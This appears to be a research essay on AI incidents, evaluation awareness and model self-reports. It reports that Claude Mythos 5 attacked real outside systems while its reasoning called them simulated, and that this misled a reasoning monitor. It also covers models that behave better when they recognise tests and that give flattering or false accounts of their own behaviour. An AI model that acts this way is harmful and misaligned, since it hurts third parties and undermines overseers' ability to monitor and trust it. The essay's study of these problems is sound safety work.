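Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, which attacked outside systems over many hours while continuing to call them simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic considers its actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet, but a model convinced that everything was fake could have acted the same way. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, which is more revealing. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens on that question and ran experiments to answer it, although it reached the wrong conclusion.

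### The same evidence, read twice

Anthropic showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1 percent as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 percent were real.

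The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies to decide whether each result was real, while the original model only sometimes raised the question itself. But this can't explain most of the gap, because even among the results on which its reasoning took a position, the original model called fewer than 2 percent real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

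The research model showed a smaller gap. A separate copy judged that 66 percent of the evidence from the period when the model was deliberating pointed to the real internet, while the model interpreted 31 percent that way in its own reasoning. Some of the evidence did favour a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast.

Anthropic also stopped the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to the attack, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. About 180 actions later, it did so in only around 15 percent. The model seems to have talked itself out of a doubt, although its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its ordinary answers and in 27 percent when Anthropic promised that no operator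 would see the reply.

Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of real harm, such as 10 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model took back the concession in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 percent. The concession and its withdrawal can't both be honest reports of the same belief, but we can't tell from the answers alone which to discard.

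### Changing the record and replaying it

Anthropic could also edit the record of an incident, run the model again from that point, and see whether its behaviour changed. This works like the interventions in the previous section, except that it changes the text the model reads instead of its activations. The method doesn't require the model to be honest about itself.

| Model | What Anthropic added or changed | What it measured | Without the edit | With the edit |
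|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the target was real | Reasoning says the target may be real | About 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the target was real | Model acts outside the test | About 45% | About 45% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Model stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A made-up company name in place of the real one | Model stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
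| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | Model acts against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Model acts against the company | 69% | 23% |

The extra evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had almost no effect on what it did, so its stated belief in a simulation was not why it continued, at least while there was any room for doubt. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan every time, although in 22 percent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

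The research model's behaviour seems to have depended more on whether its targets were real. In the actual incident it stopped attacking when it recognised a company's name. In replays from the same point it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time, which suggests that this was partly luck, but it never stopped when the name was fictional. It also abandoned the task every time Anthropic offered it a way to give up just after its original target had gone offline. So its belief that it was in a simulation probably influenced its actions, even if the goal of finishing the task had helped to produce that belief.

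Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it was dealing with a real company, and when asked, it said so 89 percent of the time. Evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted this. Its behaviour depended on whether it had permission. It said it was authorised in 75 percent of its answers, apparently because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test. An explicit note from the operator prohibiting access stopped it completely.

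Anthropic couldn't tell from the attacks alone which belief was wrong. It could find out which beliefs the attacks depended on by changing the evidence for one belief at a time.

One weakness of the replays is that the edited records still contained everything the model had done earlier, and a model tends to carry on with what it has been doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. Some of what looks like indifference to evidence may come from this tendency.

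### What the internals added

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, this tool linked activations to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The other tool describes an activation in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, a description suggested that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did.

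These results support the same conclusion as the questions and the replays, but only weakly. The description tool can make things up, and to interpret 44 out of 234 we would need to know how often it produces such descriptions when a model really is in a simulation and believes it is in one. The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could simply be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated and was about to continue. It calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own.

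Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For the narrower question of what drove the attacks, I would put more weight on the replays, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled both Anthropic in July and an automated monitor. The monitor, another language model, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions.

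The evidence best supports the conclusion that Mythos 5 could have recognised that its surroundings were real and carried on despite that possibility. It is harder to say whether it really believed it was in a simulation, because its statements, answers and actions don't fit any single stable belief, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for the model to have one. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about what it believed.

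### Evaluation awareness

Developers testing newer models have the opposite problem, because the models may correctly recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can measure its simplest form by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning or answers that it might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation.

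A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent. Someone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The newer model was not necessarily hiding anything, since it may not have considered the matter until asked. The 80 percent figure also means little unless we know how often the model mistook ordinary use for a test.

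Researchers look at a model's activations to detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. One way is to use the probes that Manek and Noël studied. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a broader method that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews the record of each test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations show the model treating the situation as a test and connect this with a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of the records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

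The 43 percent is not comparable with AISI's 96 percent, because the tests were different and Anthropic's criterion requires more than considering the possibility. The 43 percent is also based on an interpretation of activations, which doesn't establish that awareness changed the model's choice.

### Why it weakens behavioural evidence

Suppose a model would misbehave in 30 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 72 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 30 percent of the other 28 percent, or 8.4 percent of all tests. If its successor recognises 80 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, that figure will fall to 6 percent. The successor will look safer, though it would behave just as badly outside the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

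Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would never do to real people. cheema therefore objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects Mythos 5.2's choices but says little about whether it makes them better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers don't know in which direction to correct the safety results.

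Researchers could estimate the effect by steering the model away from its representation of being in a test and comparing its behaviour with and without the steering. Given Noël's results, they would need to build the steering directions from several wordings and use random directions as controls.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and two newer models in simulations of situations like the Mythos 5 incident. The simulated tasks had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might never do such things to real people, or they might, like Mythos 5, call a real environment simulated when they had a task to finish. These possibilities are hard to distinguish with a simulated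 test, because in either case the model would be correct to call its surroundings simulated.

A separate incident raised the same question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking test, and that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI's later account of its investigation (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other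 companies.

Newer models behaved better in that investigation too, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real. This guards against excusing a model too easily, but it doesn't help when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

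## Experiments on what models say about themselves

Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, but they can ask it what it would do. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states, dispositions or reasons. Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings misled Anthropic, but one case doesn't show that self-reports are useless in general. Psychologists have had the same problem with people's self-reports, and their best-known experiments suggest a way to test whether a self-report contains anything an outsider couldn't have guessed.

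### People who gave the wrong reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when interviewers asked.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". On average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

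Nisbett and Wilson also described this experiment to people who hadn't taken part, and asked how likely each pair was to have an effect. The outsiders' guesses were positively correlated with the students' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar pattern with a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. But 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and readers who hadn't seen it predicted that it would.

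Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by looking up the cause in memory. Outsiders can make the same judgment. This also accounts for many correct reports. A driver who says "I stopped because the light turned red" is right, but a passenger could correctly give the same explanation for why the driver stopped.

Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same records lacks. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80 percent of its own choices. If an observer with the same records also gets 80 percent, the model's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. If the observer gets 60 percent, the model may be using information the observer can't see. The observer has to be good at prediction, though, because a model could outperform a poor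 one without privileged access.

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report accurately on their own thinking. They pointed out that some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly, and that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a decision or coached in introspection. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's paper with a 1984 defence of verbal reports by Ericsson and Simon, who thought such reports could be very valuable when combined with other data.

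### Predicting one's own answers

Language models make the observer comparison easier, because researchers can give the observer as many records as they like. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) had models predict their own answers, then trained other models to predict the same answers. Ackerman's Second Chance Game also required a model to anticipate what it would say, but Binder and colleagues asked for the prediction directly. A model's statement about what it would do in a given situation is a self-prediction, and researchers can score it.

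In one task, a model has to continue "Near the summits of Mount", and writes "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the prompt and ask what the second character of its response would be, to which the right answer is "u". They ask about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the question and continue the sentence. They also ask whether the model would give an even or an odd number, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models have to reply without written reasoning.

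Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
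|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at about 35 percent. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was only 0.8 points more accurate at predicting itself than other models were at predicting it.

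The predictions also contained information missing from the training examples. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second character is then "a" 70 percent of the time, but the training examples gave only the most likely answer, not these percentages. Even so, training on its own answers reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 in one task. Training to predict another model reduced the gap only to 21.3.

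Finally, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict its own answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

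Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out what it would write and then reads off the second character, much as Sonnet 4.5 seems to work out "spider" before the number of legs. This would explain why it failed on longer outputs. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and GPT-4o predicted even the third word of its output no better than always guessing the most common answer would. The models also failed to detect when an opinion in the prompt would bias their answer. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except on a task much like the training tasks.

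### A nearly identical observer

GPT-4o might predict Llama badly simply because the two models were trained on different data and behave differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for observers as similar as possible to the model being predicted. Their 21 open models included copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights.

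They tested knowledge of grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences with its replies when asked which was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model's replies draw on its own knowledge of grammar, they should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical copy.

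Song and colleagues found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. A model's replies matched another model's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were, but they matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave no evidence of privileged access either. The models understood the questions, since their replies were mostly right, but the replies and the probabilities often disagreed about which sentence was better. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

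The comparison with a copy is a hard test to pass, because if the two copies have almost the same probabilities, even a model with perfect access to its own could do only slightly better than the copy. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on null results. It also suggests that a model's replies might not match its probabilities because the model may answer questions about grammar from facts it has learned, while its probabilities depend on its skill at producing sentences. People can likewise state a rule of grammar and then break it.

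The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues also found that models could hardly predict their own behaviour before training, and Song and colleagues did no training. The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. Binder and colleagues would say that a model has privileged access if it predicts its answer by working through it, because other kinds of model can't do the same. But a very similar model might predict that answer well by working out its own, as a person might with an identical twin's choices. Song and colleagues require the model to predict itself better than such a similar model can.

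Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find a self-prediction advantage without training. The tasks were to predict a particular word of a model's next response, predict its choices in ethical dilemmas, and identify which of five versions of a question had produced a response. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models were neither near-identical copies nor trained on the target's answers, so they were weaker observers than those in either of the earlier studies.

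One result from Naphade and colleagues is harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in a dilemma after reasoning at length. The predicted probabilities were closer to its eventual choices than the probabilities it gave when it answered the dilemma straight away. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has information about what it will choose after reasoning. But it might instead give less extreme probabilities when asked for a prediction, which would bring them closer to its eventual choices whenever those were mixed.

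### Injecting a concept

All these experiments compare a self-report with an output. Researchers who can alter a model's activations can also test whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this in several Claude models, using a form of steering called concept injection.

Lindsey first computed a direction for each concept. For "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept's direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered, and on the rest left the activations unchanged.

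A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and correctly identified it. The model also had to report the thought before using the word. Otherwise, it could have noticed that it kept writing about dust and inferred the injection from that, as any reader of the text could. In one late-layer trial, for example, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

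Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. Neither reported an injected thought in any of the 100 trials without an injection. When the injection was too weak, they usually failed to detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the response, and the model might, for example, claim to see a speck of dust. Sometimes the injection affected the answer without the model reporting it, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

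Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes the model more inclined to say yes by repeating the injections with unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The model didn't say yes any more often. Another possibility is that the model reports a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept. In another version, Lindsey therefore invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could do so without reporting a thought. It still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials.

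The success rate depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses with an injection suggested that the model had noticed it. The results also cover only models from 2025. The two most capable models did best, but capability was otherwise a poor guide to success.

In a separate experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" in the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Someone with access to the activations can therefore make a model claim it intended a word it didn't choose.

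### What detection shows

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It has to be accurate, and it has to be grounded, meaning it depends on the internal state it describes. A model may correctly say that it is a neural network because it learned this in training, but that report isn't grounded. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 wasn't grounded either. The state must also affect the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it is in that state.

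On the trials that succeed, the injection experiments are good evidence for the first three requirements. The fourth is harder to establish. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "love" only because the push made that word more likely. Asking first whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less plausible, but Lindsey acknowledges not having found the required representation.

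A simpler mechanism might produce both parts of the answer. One process could detect that the activations are unusual, which would be enough for the model to say yes. The injected direction could then make the model name the concept, as steering ordinarily does. The results with random directions fit this account fairly well. When these were injected at a higher strength, the model reported a thought on 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. A model that worked this way would have real but very limited access to its internals, because it could detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

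*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reviews the wider dispute. Morris and Plunkett argue that a model could report a state accurately without the report depending on that state, because a parallel structure in the network happens to match the state. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour may never be enough to show that a model represents its own state as a separate thing. A higher success rate wouldn't settle this disagreement, which resembles the one about belief in the first section.

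Geiping trained models to report internal facts that, unlike injected thoughts, occur in normal use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at some layers sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Geiping asked questions such as which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a guess would almost always be wrong, and no text about AI contains the answer, but anyone with access to the activations can check it. The models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. So a model can learn to report an internal state reliably, but ordinary training gives it no direct practice at this.

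### What models say they would do

A developer usually wants to know something less exotic, such as how often a model will lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can answer questions like this about themselves. They used nine evaluations:

- favouring or disfavouring people by demographic group in decisions such as loans
- using a forbidden tool under escalating pressure
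- answering exam questions correctly
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing an answer that earns more points but that the model believes is wrong
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat

The twelve "models" were six small and mid-sized ones, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

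Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often each model showed the tested behaviour in each one. In the evaluation of whether models abandon correct answers, the conditions were exam subjects. A model might abandon correct answers on 10 percent of history questions and 40 percent of law questions, and a good prediction would give law a higher rate than history. They scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates, then averaged the scores over models and evaluations. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

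| What the predictor had to go on | Whose behaviour the question was about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
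| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, shown to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of the other models | Nobody asked a question | 0.53 |

Plain self-reports predicted almost nothing about the model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but there was no clear difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the noise. The other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour somewhat better than its own answers did.

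The 0.53 comes from measured behaviour that the models making predictions never saw, so Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that self-reports should have beaten. It shows how much of a model's behaviour depends on the situation and is common to most models. A developer who has measured similar models can already forecast a model's behaviour better than the model itself can.

A model can have self-knowledge only where there is something particular to it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this share of the variation as

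1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could achieve given the noise in the measurements. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, the share would be about 0.56. It was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because the models found the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure to show self-knowledge about exam accuracy therefore means little.

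The two airline evaluations were more likely to reveal self-knowledge, but the useful information in a model's answers about itself wasn't specific to that model. With the exact items, questions about the model itself gave correlations of 0.11 for breaking rules and 0.22 for handing over the customer, while questions about AI agents in general gave −0.09 and 0.02. But the other models' answers about themselves gave similar or higher correlations, 0.24 and 0.21. Each correlation also rests on only seven conditions per model, and the models saw just the start of what could be a long conversation.

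Blandfort and Pawar ran a more direct check by comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour. With the exact items, the answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. They also had models read each other's records, and a model used its own record no better than another model's. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. A model seems to answer in the first person from a theory of how AI assistants behave, which it could have learned from text about them.

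The item-based self-predictions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after removing what the average behaviour of other models could predict. That may be a trace of self-knowledge, or the model may just have read the items in a way that the average didn't capture.

The large models were no better than the smaller ones at describing themselves in plain self-report. Their advantage was 0.02 on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

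### Answers that flatter the model

The one clear effect of the word "you" was that models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves, so they weren't just lowering every number.

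The model often answered that it would never show the behaviour in question. When asked how often it would give up a correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 percent for every subject. Asking what "you" would do seems to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", rather than the kind of estimate prompted by asking about AI agents. In the item-by-item comparison, 27 percent of the pairs had exactly zero for the model and a higher number for AI agents, and only 3 percent had the reverse.

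Part of the 0.04 therefore reflects denial, because a model that always answers zero doesn't reveal any knowledge it may have. To get around this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model said only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, not which ones. The correlation was still 0.00 on the four evaluations they tried. Asking a model in which of two situations it would be more likely to misbehave worked better, with an average of 0.22. They could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and some models may have recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

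A model's promise not to misbehave is therefore weak evidence that it won't. Blandfort and Pawar recommend that developers who have to ask a model how it would behave show it the exact situation and ask what AI agents in general would do.

### Questionnaires

Psychologists usually collect self-reports with questionnaires, and many researchers have given language models questionnaires written for people. When a model's answers don't match its behaviour, the reason may be that the questions don't suit language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided this problem by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

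Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers were very consistent and fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five traits.

The average correlation between what models said about themselves and how people rated them was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People judged guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings of it had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

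Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose also wrote hardly more words than the others (0.12). The question format mattered too, since models that scored high on a trait when they rated direct statements did not tend to score high on it when they chose between actions in a short scenario.

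Contreras's test of self-knowledge is stricter than Blandfort and Pawar's in one respect. A general theory of AI assistants can help a model predict which situations will tempt it, since they will probably tempt other models too. But it can't help a model describe how it differs from other models, which is what Contreras compared. The two studies tested for self-knowledge in different ways and neither found it, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

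Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which models' stated preferences or values predicted their behaviour in particular settings, including one by Slama and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute. Blandfort and Pawar object that such studies don't compare these predictions with forecasts made without consulting the model. For example, if a model says it prefers easy tasks and then works harder on them, the prediction is correct, but someone who had never used that model might have made the same prediction.

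Researchers should also be careful about who rates the behaviour. Contreras had both people and language models rate the responses. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who used only AI raters might have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

### One answer and many situations

Binder and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict its own answers better than an observer can, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost nothing specific to the model. The studies differed in training, but that doesn't fully explain their different results. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on single answers with Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. But the correlation between its plain self-reports and its behaviour across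 situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they call an interpretation and not a finding. When a model reads a prompt, it computes what it would say next, so that information is already in its activations. Training only has to connect that information to the answer about the second character. But a model never computes how often it gives in to users across twenty law questions. That rate results from its weights, and to find it the model would have to run through all twenty conversations and count. Similarly, people can easily say what they would order from the menu in front of them, but may have little idea how often they order fish.

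This can't be the full explanation, because the item-based questions only asked the model to predict its behaviour on one item at a time, and the researchers did the averaging. If training had taught Llama to run through its own answers, these predictions should have improved a good deal, but their correlation only rose from 0.45 to 0.50. Blandfort and Pawar think the remaining difficulty is that a model's behaviour varies from one run to the next. Another possibility is that Llama could run through its answer but did so only when the question looked like the ones in its training.

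They suggest having the model write out its answer to each item before making a prediction, which would show whether it fails to use an ability it has. For open models, they also propose training a probe to predict the model's rates from its activations while it answers. If the probe succeeded where the self-report failed, the model would encode the information without reporting it.

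## The circularity problem in checking self-predictions against behaviour

Even if one of these methods made a model's self-predictions match its behaviour in every test, a developer would still have to decide whether to believe its predictions about untested situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that long tasks involving tools and several parties are particularly resource-intensive to simulate faithfully. Those are also the tasks where asking the model to predict its behaviour would be most useful.

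### The argument in steps

1. Developers want self-predictions mainly for situations in which they can't observe the model's behaviour.
2. They shouldn't rely on these predictions without evidence that they are accurate.
3. That evidence comes from comparing self-predictions with behaviour.
4. Developers can make the comparison only where they can observe the behaviour.
5. The evidence therefore covers the situations in which developers least need self-predictions.

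So far this is an ordinary problem of extrapolation. A grocer can check the scales with known weights and then use them on apples of unknown weight, because nothing about apples should make the scales work differently. A model, however, may behave differently when nobody can observe it. Trying to show that its self-predictions remain accurate in unobserved situations leads to circular reasoning, because developers would need to know what the model does there or take its word for it.

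Step 4 does not always hold, because some situations are possible to test but take a lot of work. A developer who can test only 50 of 5,000 scenarios could choose the 50 at random, and the accuracy of the self-predictions on those would be a fair estimate for the rest. But nobody can take a random sample of situations that are impossible to stage, such as one in which the model has correctly concluded that nobody can stop it. Step 3 also leaves out evidence from the model's internals, which may offer another way to avoid the circularity.

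### What agreement and disagreement show

Even when developers can check a self-prediction, a match may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 test situations and predicts that it will behave well in all of them. It is right 95 times, although its predictions contain no information about which situations it will misbehave in. If it makes the same prediction for 100 situations of an untested kind and misbehaves in 40 of them, it is right only 60 times.

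Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, designed their scoring to address this problem. They asked 18 models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They then subtracted from each score what a simple rule would get by using only the model's overall tendencies. If edits change a model's answer 5 percent of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95 before the subtraction and zero after it.

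The models had some skill by this measure, but they made surprising mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would make no difference. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' questionnaire answers with how they carried out everyday tasks as agents. On average, the answer a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour 50.9 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for random guessing. Someone who guessed what most agents do might also beat 33.3 percent, so the gap doesn't show that the models were describing themselves.

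Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a model predicts that it would lie in 10 percent of cases, and then lies in two of five test runs. It may not know how often it lies, or it may know and give a false figure. Its prediction may have covered different cases from those in the test. The difference could also be due to chance, since a model that lies 10 percent of the time would lie at least twice in about 8 percent of five-run tests.

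Blandfort and Pawar identify eight places where a self-prediction can go wrong, from the wording of the question to the scoring of the behaviour. Some of these failures could produce the same transcript, for example when a model makes up an answer, sincerely repeats what it has read about AI assistants, or consistently misreports.

### When the check isn't independent

Checking a model's self-prediction against its behaviour is most useful if whatever distorts the prediction doesn't also distort the behaviour. But a model may realise it is being tested both when it is asked for the prediction and when its behaviour is measured. The table shows three imaginary models.

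| Model | Misbehaviour it predicts | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use | How the prediction looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 30% | Wrong |
| B | 0% | 0% | 30% | Right |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | Right |

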